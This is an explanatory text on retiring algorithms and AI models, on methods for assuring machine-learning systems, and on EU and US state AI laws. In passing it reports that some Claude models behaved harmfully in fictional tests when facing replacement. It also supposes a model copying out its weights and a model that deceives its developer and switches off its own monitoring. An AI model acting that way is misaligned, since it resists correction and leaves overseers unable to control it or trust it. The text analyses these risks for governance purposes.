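Owners sometimes withdraw a system because other people demand it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Of these algorithms, 24 counted as abandoned, including any that at least one customer had dropped, and 16 were still in use. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation from a range of fields, so the 60% abandoned is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed.

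Campaigns against an algorithm typically began when people discovered it or the harm it did. Critics then gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner. Early disclosure made their work easier. Missouri announced a home-care algorithm before using it, so legal aid groups and researchers could estimate its effects on 1,200 patients in advance. By contrast, Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public knew about it.

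Algorithms also lasted longer when other work depended on them. Owners could withdraw a stand-alone chatbot fairly easily. But when a court ruled against the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, officials had to set up another process in a hurry. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners plan and budget for a replacement while designing the system.

### Effects that outlast the system

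Withdrawing an algorithm does not change the decisions it has already influenced. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner dropped an algorithm after using it, the owner had not reconsidered its past decisions. To their knowledge, employers did not rescreen rejected job applicants, and officials did not reopen closed child welfare cases. Idaho was an exception, because a legal settlement restored people's original home-care budgets. In Arkansas, three people whose care the state had cut received $460,000 between them, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. Another reason to keep scores and logs is that an owner who wants to correct old decisions needs to know which ones the algorithm influenced.

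A product may also survive after one customer drops it. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, but its maker kept other customers and renamed itself Geolitica a month later. In 2023 another police technology company bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of its predictive policing algorithms.

Even after an owner revises a decision, the algorithm can still influence it. For *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers about the 2020 grading model in Bangladesh, where many schools use British exams. The model required teachers to rank the students in each subject without ties, even if two were equally good. When the exam boards withdrew the model, they used the grades teachers had already submitted, and nobody graded the students again.

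Suppose two equally good students are just above the border between an A and a B. A teacher who can treat them equally would give both an A, but one who has to rank them may give the lower-ranked student a B because that seems more consistent. The student keeps the B after the model is retired. Every teacher who spoke to Ehsan and colleagues said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

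This is good evidence that the ranking affected the grades, but it doesn't show by how much. The teachers were answering a direct question at least a year later, and nobody compared their grades with grades given without a ranking. All 33 students received grades at least as high as under the model. Any remaining harm is therefore the difference between a student's revised grade and the grade a teacher would have given without the ranking, but no teacher gave grades that way.

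### Retired language models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, then restored it within days after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% of the posts described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. Users also complained that OpenAI had given no warning and had taken away their choice of model. The posts record users' objections, but they can't be used to estimate how many users shared them, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

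OpenAI (2026) next tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT with 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that it would remove the model on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is a reasonable measure of whether a model is worth the cost of running, but a poor measure of what users would lose. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. Someone who tries the model out of curiosity counts as much as someone who has built a business around it. The figure also depends partly on OpenAI's decisions, since the company had made a newer model the default and users had to choose GPT-4o themselves.

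Emotional attachment is even harder to use as a measure. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the same movement and found that users valued relationships they had built with the model over time. Wu also notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Attachment can be a reason to keep a model or to retire it, and its strength alone does not show whether the model was good for the user. Researchers would have to follow users' wellbeing before and after the change to find out.

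Developers could also use OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs call a model. This access did not change at first, but on 17 February OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the updated version used in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the most recent fixed copy still on offer dated from November 2024. OpenAI may have kept later versions privately, but outside researchers could no longer rerun the model that most people had used in 2025. That makes it harder to check OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, or a user's claim about a particular conversation.

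Organisations often get more time than individuals. OpenAI offers them a limited transition period on selected older models, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. They may need it often, since OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. All four list shutdown dates and recommended replacements, but Google omits the dates on which it gave notice, and its page no longer includes models it retired before November 2025.

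Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also write a report on each retired model and interview the model about its development and use. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models and the value of old models for research. It also cites safety, because some Claude models behaved harmfully in tests with fictional scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests that matter morally.

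Anthropic tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users. The company does not promise to act on such requests, though it did publish a guide for users changing models. It also warns that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview.

Preserving weights is cheap compared with keeping models in service, because the cost of service grows roughly with the number of models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full use of the company's retirement process. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to API customers on request. The company does not promise to keep other models available after retirement.

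*On model weight preservation* objects that keeping every model could be reckless. If a model turned out to be able to help people make biological weapons, for example, someone might steal its stored weights, or an AI system might copy them out. Anthropic's commitment has no exception for such a case. Storing the weights offline would reduce the risk. Only deleting every copy would remove it, but investigators could then no longer test the model to find out what had gone wrong.

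## Trials of methods for correcting early choices

Some of the abandoned projects above had no agreed success criteria, and others continued long after their teams first had trouble getting reliable labels. Safety engineers, AI researchers and regulators have designed detailed procedures that make teams justify early choices while they can still change them, but few people have tested whether these procedures work.

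### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a written argument that connects evidence, step by step, to a claim about a system. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to machine learning, with a six-stage process that runs alongside the development of the model.

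| AMLAS stage | What the team does | In the hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out how the model could contribute to harm, before choosing any metric | A patient deteriorates, the alarm stays silent and no nurse comes |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns each danger into measurable requirements and checks them by expert review or simulation | Flag at least 80% of deteriorating patients, with no more than seven false alarms for each correct one |
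| 3. Data | Specifies relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, and collects separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Include enough patients with kidney disease |
| 4. Model learning | Builds and tests candidate models, and logs the reasons for each choice | Record why the cut-off is where it is |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers check every requirement on data that the developers have not seen | Test on records from another hospital |
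| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the full system and tests it in realistic situations | Check what happens when laboratory results arrive late |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in part of the argument from a template and cites the documents that support it. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence. After a failed test, the team may have to return to any earlier stage, including the requirements.

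Suppose the alarm team had chosen accuracy as its success metric, with a threshold of 95%. As shown earlier, an alarm that never sounds would meet that threshold, while a working one would not. Following AMLAS should expose this problem at stage 2, before the team collects its main data. Hawkins and colleagues do not accept general performance measures as safety requirements, because some errors do more harm than others. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than one that misreads it as 30 mph. The alarm team would have to explain how 95% accuracy prevents the danger it identified at stage 1, and a reviewer could point out that the silent alarm misses every deteriorating patient. The requirements in the table would rule out the silent alarm and accept the working one.

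The use of transfers as a proxy is harder to catch, because a requirement to flag 80% of transfers seems to address the danger. The team could notice the problem at stage 1, when it describes the hospital. Hawkins and colleagues mention that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on demand and capacity. A team that recorded these influences on admission at its own hospital would know that a transfer depends partly on whether a bed is free. Reviewers at stage 2 could also notice that the requirement leaves out patients who deteriorate on the ward.

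If they don't, specialists can check a sample of the labels at stage 3. In the earlier ward example, ten of the 960 patients without a transfer had deteriorated. A random sample of 50 of the 960 charts would have only a 42% chance of including any of the ten, so finding none could easily be falsely reassuring. A sample of 300 would have a 98% chance.

Labels can matter a great deal even when the target is right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model's errors fell by 30% after three eye specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

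A safety case also depends on the list of dangers drawn up at the start, and AMLAS assumes that the safety analysis of the wider system got that list right. One of its sample requirements is that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing. If this were a company's only requirement about pedestrians, its car could meet it and still hit someone crossing elsewhere, as the pedestrian hit by Uber's car was.

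People arguing that their system is safe may also look mainly for evidence that it is. AMLAS partly guards against this by having the verification team look for realistic ways to make the model fail and by hiding the team's test data from the developers.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to a machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. This is good evidence that a team can work through the process, but a single safety case with no comparison cannot show that AMLAS finds faults that ordinary testing would miss.

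### Readiness levels

NASA rates new technologies by how ready they are for use. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts this scale to machine learning. The 2021 preprint describes ten levels, from 0 (an idea) to 9 (a system in use). A project moves up only after a review, and a short document called a TRL Card records its data, results, assumptions and known weaknesses.

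The reviewers change as the project advances. At level 0, the head of the research team checks the idea and its mathematics. Other researchers review the first experiments at level 1, and engineers join at level 3. Product managers often first see the project at level 4, when the team tries it on real data from the intended use. At level 8, just before deployment, a panel representing everyone with a stake in the system reviews every requirement. Owners continue to review the system regularly once it is in use.

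Level 4 should lead the team to question the alarm's accuracy metric, because the team then has to add measures that matter to users, such as the number of false positives. But by then the researchers may have spent three levels improving accuracy and planning their data around it. Inviting a nurse to the level 1 review would be an easy way to raise the question sooner.

Any change to a deployed system sends it back to level 7, where engineers test how it works with other software, or to a lower level. It must then pass the later reviews again. If the alarm company replaced transfers with a better target, the team would need new labels and a new discussion of what users need, so the system should return to level 4 or lower.

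Lavin and colleagues support the method with five examples from their own work. In a project to find meteors in video of the night sky, a mixed panel at level 4 helped the team recognise and deal with unbalanced data. Lavin and colleagues believe the team would probably have overlooked the solutions to this problem without the review. They may be right, but nobody ran the same project without the levels for comparison. In another project, on inspecting brain tissue, specialists steered the team towards measures that mattered to users.

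A high level is also weak evidence that a system measures the right thing. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review that rates published studies on a similar scale, reserves the top level for systems with regulatory clearance or adoption at several centres, and treats this rating as separate from scientific quality. The first Epic sepsis model would have reached that level because hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, even though it missed most sepsis cases at Michigan.

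### Third-party assurance

Reviewers who work for the developer may hesitate to tell a manager that a project has the wrong goal. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a procedure for outside assessors in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their usage, an audit examines a system's results, mostly after deployment, while *assurance* also examines how the team works and can take place throughout development.

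The assessor first identifies people to interview in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. The interviews cover eight stages: value proposition (whether an AI system is worth building), problem formulation, data collection, data processing, modelling, testing, deployment and monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a table of written criteria to grade the process and its results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

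The criteria for problem formulation apply to the choice of an early metric. To get the top grade, a team must consider enough ways of turning the organisation's problem into a technical one, and do preliminary work on the consequences, before choosing. An alarm team that used accuracy as its metric without considering alternatives would get the lowest grade.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, and they interviewed four employees about it. The company had built the tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not consulted users enough at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed the tool.

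The other system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven interviewees, an end user, wanted to know how the model would affect later outcomes but had no way to find out. Three different teams had worked on the system, and some participants struggled to remember or explain early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable at the value-proposition stage, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

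Six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance also saw a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. They generally found the procedure thorough and easy to learn, but they had not used it. One specialist doubted that any organisation they had worked with would submit to outside assurance.

The interviews uncovered serious problems in both projects, which is encouraging, but the rest of the procedure was tested less rigorously. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents from either system, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They had also used the first project to develop the grading criteria, so it could not test those criteria independently. They assessed both projects after the decisions had been made, so it is unclear whether a team would have changed its plans if an assessor had raised the same problems earlier.

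### CIRCLE

Another approach starts with the people who will live with the system. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose a six-stage evaluation, whose name stands for contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Their example is a chatbot for schools:

1. Teachers, school leaders and others say what matters to them. One concern is that teachers and students may rely on the chatbot too much. The evaluators define this as a construct.
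2. The evaluators decide what behaviour would reveal over-reliance and design a test.
3. They run the test with a varied group of participants, including people who do not normally use AI.
4. They analyse the results, for example by counting how often teachers check quizzes that the chatbot has written.
5. They discuss the findings with the people concerned, who help interpret them.
6. They monitor the chatbot in use and revise the constructs and measures as conditions change.

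Nurses might worry that colleagues will check patients less often when the pager has not gone off. Evaluators could then count those checks before and after the hospital introduces the alarm. A test on stored records could not reveal this problem, whichever summary number the team chose.

Schwartz and colleagues intend CIRCLE mainly for validation, when a system already exists. For the alarm, CIRCLE's first stage would be most useful during design, while the nurses' answers could still affect the target variable and the data the hospital stores.

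Interviews can also mislead evaluators about what matters. False alarms are easier to notice than patients the system misses, so interviewing only nurses could give false alarms too much weight. Evaluators should also interview patients' families and the doctors who review unexpected deaths.

Schwartz and colleagues offer the classroom example as an illustration and do not report a trial. They acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests and that many teams could not carry it out alone. A small hospital might get much of the benefit from a few careful interviews and one extra measure.

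### Pre-approved change plans

A maker that improves its medical device may have to wait for regulators to review the new version. To reduce these waits, the FDA lets makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with an AI device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on data from new patients. It explains what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what results an update must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

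For example, the alarm company might plan to retrain its model every year. A new version would replace the old one only if it caught at least 80% of transfers, with a specificity of at least 90%, on recent records from three hospitals. Because the plan fixes the target, the test and the limits in advance, the company cannot choose a flattering metric after seeing the results.

The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If the company tests five new versions that each catch only 78% of transfers in the long run, using 200 new transfers for each test, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will reach 80% by luck.

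A change plan does not correct a bad proxy and may make it last longer. Yearly retraining can also repeat the feedback loop described earlier, in which preventing a transfer makes a sick patient look safe. The company would probably need a new submission to change the target, so it has a reason to keep the old one. It could reduce this risk by including a check against clinicians' judgments in the original plan. Researchers would have to compare devices updated under such plans with similar devices updated in other ways to find out whether the plans help patients, because FDA approval means only that the regulator finds a plan acceptable.

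### What audits cover

Audits, which some laws require, might catch what these procedures miss. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI system's parts work with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems. They found 58, of which 65.5% proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

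| What the audit covers | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Input data | 87.9% |
| The model | 67.2% |
| The model's output | 65.5% |
| The setting where people use the system | 51.7% |
| How users interact with the system | 48.3% |

Audits of the alarm would therefore probably look at its data, but only about half would look at how nurses use it. Some audits also treat the model's score as if it described the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of skin-cancer classifiers that claimed to examine systems but measured only the models' performance.

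The audits most often assessed technical performance (69.0%), followed by transparency (56.9%). The ten most common qualities did not include whether the target variable represents the construct. The three qualities that dealt specifically with how parts fit together were all rarely assessed: compatibility (10.3%), completeness (8.6%) and oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority over decisions (6.9%). An auditor could confirm that the alarm predicts transfers accurately and that its methods are public without asking whether transfers were the right thing to predict.

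Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues suggest that independent audits are uncommon partly because outsiders often cannot see the data or the model. Auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, had to limit their work to one product because they lacked access to others. Auditing practice may have improved since the review's database searches in November 2024. The searches also favoured academic work, so they may have missed audits that companies carried out but did not publish.

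### What a comparative trial would measure

Most of the evidence for these methods consists of designs, demonstrations by their inventors, small pilots and expert opinion. This evidence justifies trying the easier steps, such as asking nurses what they need and checking a sample of labels, but it is too weak to show which method works best or whether a full safety case is worth the extra work.

Kim and colleagues say that properly testing whether the methods work would require a randomised study that follows systems over time. Researchers could randomly assign new projects to one of the methods or to a simpler, equally long review by a nurse and a statistician. Without the simpler review, they could not tell whether the method itself helped or whether any extra attention would have helped as much.

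| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the target represents the construct | Specialists who do not know which method a team used judge a sample of cases |
| When the team found a fault | The team keeps dated records of every change to its target or metric |
| Effects on people | Researchers compare outcomes for everyone the system could affect, such as deaths among all ward patients |
| Cost | Teams record staff hours and delays |
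| Good projects lost | Independent experts assess the projects that teams stopped |

The researchers would also have to keep abandoned projects in the analysis. Otherwise, the results would leave out the benefit of a method that leads teams to drop their worst ideas.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 30% of ordinary projects reached release with a seriously flawed target, and a method cut this to 15%, the trial would need about 240 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need several years to follow the patients or users.

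Researchers could first run a smaller experiment in which many teams review the same project plan, some with the method and some without. The plan would contain a deliberate fault, such as accuracy as the success metric for detecting a condition that affects 2% of patients, and the researchers would count how many teams notice it. If half of the teams noticed the fault unaided and 80% did with the method, about 80 teams in total would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also give some teams a sound plan, because a method that makes teams object to everything would also expose every planted fault.

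## Legal duties at each stage

Most of the methods in the previous section are voluntary, but some laws now require similar steps, such as choosing a metric before testing or sending risk assessments to a government office. These laws differ most in when a developer's duties begin, with some applying only from release and others during training.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes its most detailed duties on *high-risk* systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, or systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The hospital alarm would probably belong to the second group.

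These requirements do not apply yet, so there is no experience of how well they work. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect a week earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems in regulated products, Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

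The table lists the main duties for a high-risk system.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Article 9: assess risks, and define metrics and thresholds before testing | None | No routine role |
| Data | Article 10: check the data for gaps and bias, and state what they are meant to measure | None | Can ask for the data later |
| Training | Article 11: document how the team designed and built the system | None | Can ask for the documents later |
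| Evaluation | Articles 9 and 15: test the system and make sure it is accurate enough | None | Article 60: approves real-world tests of stand-alone systems |
| Deployment | Article 13: give deployers instructions, including accuracy figures | Article 26: follow the instructions and appoint competent people to oversee the system | Can check that the system complies |
| Monitoring | Articles 72 and 73: collect performance data and report serious incidents | Article 26: watch the system, warn the provider of risks and suspend use if necessary | Investigates incidents and can order corrections |
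| Retirement | Article 18: keep the technical documents for ten years after release | Article 26: keep logs for at least six months | Can order a withdrawal or recall |

The Act does not require anyone to plan for a system's retirement. A hospital could delete the alarm's logs after six months without breaking Article 26, and then be unable to answer a complaint three years later. Laws on medical records might require the hospital to keep more.

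### Choosing metrics in advance

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. They can test at any point in development but must do so before release. Setting the metrics in advance should prevent a company from trying 20 and reporting the one its system happened to pass.

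"Prior" means before the test, and the test may come long after the team has collected its data and trained the model. A company could comply by choosing its metric the day before the final test, when it is too late to collect records of the patients it overlooked.

"Probabilistic thresholds" could also mean more than one thing. Suppose the alarm catches 160 of 200 deteriorating patients and the threshold is 80%. The alarm passes if the threshold applies to the observed score, but it fails if the company has to be confident that the true sensitivity is at least 80%, because a true sensitivity of 74% is also compatible with this result. Technical standards could settle which meaning applies.

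The Act requires metrics to suit the system's intended purpose. This would probably rule out accuracy as the alarm's success metric, since an alarm that never sounded would score 98%. A reviewer might accept intensive-care transfers, which look more suitable. But Article 10 requires the provider to record its assumptions about what its data measure, so the alarm company would have to write down that it treats a transfer as a sign of deterioration. A reviewer who read that could ask about patients who deteriorate but stay on the ward. The Act also requires the technical documentation to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.

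Writing an assumption down does not test it. The company could still truthfully tell hospitals in its instructions that the alarm catches 90% of transfers, even if it catches only 76% of deteriorating patients. Whether anyone questions the assumption before release depends largely on who reviews the documents. Providers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, but an outside body often has to check a medical device, which makes it more likely that someone will question the assumption behind the alarm.

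Article 9 also requires providers to keep reviewing risks throughout the lifecycle, using monitoring data, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This duty covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The alarm company would not have to solve a hospital's shortage of beds, but it could warn the hospital that the shortage affects what the alarm's score means.

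Some checks require sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial disparity in the health algorithm only because they knew which patients were Black. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, under the same safeguards. A hospital could therefore use sensitive data to check the alarm for bias itself if it had no other way to do so.

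### Research and tests before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of an AI system before a provider puts it on the market or into service. This exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25).

The exclusion is of limited use to a company that releases its alarm, because the company must then show that it managed its data properly and defined its metrics before testing. It therefore needs records from a period when the Act did not yet apply to its work. If it abandons the alarm before release, it never has to produce them. The exclusion mainly benefits developers of systems that never reach the market, and it leaves any harm those systems cause during development to other laws.

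Tests in real-world conditions are an exception to the exclusion. For stand-alone high-risk systems, Article 60 requires a test plan that a regulator has approved, informed consent from the people involved in most cases, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test normally lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of the same length. A company that tries a hiring program on real applicants therefore has duties before it sells a single copy. (Medical devices have their own rules for clinical trials.)

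Internet access makes it harder to say where a laboratory test of an AI agent ends. The agent may run on its developer's computers and still enter somebody else's, as in the Medicare case. The Act's rules for real-world tests suit a planned trial with known participants much better than an agent that goes somewhere unexpected.

The Act treats internal use differently from testing, because a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. On one reading, the exclusion therefore no longer covers an unreleased model once a developer's European staff use it for their daily work, unless the model exists solely for scientific research. Regulators may still have trouble enforcing this, because they often do not know which internal systems exist.

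### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a shop that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It must then justify the metrics and account for the data, although it chose almost none of the training data. The original provider must give the shop the necessary information, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

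Retraining can blur the line between deployer and provider. Suppose a hospital retrains the alarm on its own patients' data, as hospitals can with the second Epic sepsis model. The hospital would probably remain a deployer if the company planned for this and covered it in its original assessment, but it would probably become the provider if it decided by itself to predict deaths instead of transfers.

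### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. As described earlier, a useful alarm may appear to get worse if the alarm company's monitoring plan counts only transfers, so the plan should include a second measure.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. They usually have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of medical devices report most injuries under device law instead.

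These deadlines don't help when the alarm fails to sound for a patient and nobody notices. A provider that regularly reviews a sample of charts would find some of these cases, so Article 72 may be more useful than Article 73 for detecting them.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks* (large-scale risks to the public), including those from development as well as from release and use.

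A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk in advance and to assess the model throughout its lifecycle. They run quick evaluations at preset points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. They also agree to go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable.

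A general-purpose model can therefore come under review months before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas the alarm company has to justify its early choices only when it releases its product. This makes sense because a powerful model may do damage during training or testing. But the developer still sets most of its own risk levels, so an early evaluation can miss whatever the developer did not think to measure. The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

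### State laws on frontier models

Three American states have passed similar laws on *frontier models*, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.

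AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, contains the text of the Californian law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or evading control.

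The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model extensively inside the company. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

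The law leaves the choice of threshold to the developer, so a developer that picks a poor measure of danger can follow its framework perfectly and still miss the danger. But the developer can't quietly relax a threshold when a model exceeds it, because it must publish any important change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Which incidents developers must report

Californian developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

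- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these requires the developer to have released the model, and the report has to state whether the incident involved internal use, so the law covers incidents before release. But the threshold is high. On the known facts, the Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured and there was no known catastrophic damage.

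The deception category excludes behavior in evaluations designed to bring out deception. Suppose an unreleased model deceives its developer and switches off its own monitoring while writing code for staff. The developer must report this if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but need not report the same behavior as an incident if it occurs in such an evaluation.

The exception is reasonable because developers might make fewer attempts to provoke bad behaviour if they had to report every success. But such a test may give the earliest warning that a model is dangerous. The result should still affect the company's risk assessments, and possibly its summaries to the state, but the company writes those itself. A compromise would be to require developers to report how many such tests they ran and how often models failed, without treating each failure as an incident.

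New York uses the same four categories but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A short deadline therefore reduces only the delay after discovery. In the Medicare case, most of the delay before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency came before its security team had recorded the incident.

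New York is stricter than California in several other ways. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles risks. Developers need the regulator's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California they only have to give written notice of a reasonable schedule. Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and filing it does not mean the state has approved the model.

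The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* likewise requires frameworks to cover internal use and models that circumvent oversight. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 large developers must undergo independent audits every year, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). An auditor checking compliance could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, but would also have to question the framework's thresholds to find out whether it measures the right things.

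All three laws set a limit of 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this general approach. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, so California should let them design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check their claims. It also says the state needs to decide how detailed frameworks should be and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Getting enough information seems especially important given how few incidents meet the definition. A year without reports could mean that models were safe, that developers did not look hard, or that what they found did not meet the definition.

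### Federal proposals

The United States had no comparable federal statute as of early December 2026. In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters named six companies that had agreed to do so: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. These auditors could look at systems before release, but a company could stop cooperating with them without breaking the law.

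Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would apply earliest in the lifecycle. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. They could therefore see a model before staff came to depend on it, when it is easier to change course. The government could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait.

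Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would provide the tests under both this bill and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version of Trahan's bill would have allowed the Commerce Secretary to suspend development or internal use in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An order would normally require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. For either kind of order, the government would need good information about a model that outsiders could not yet use.

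None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But in June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then stopping states from regulating the same matters (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

### OpenAI's reporting framework

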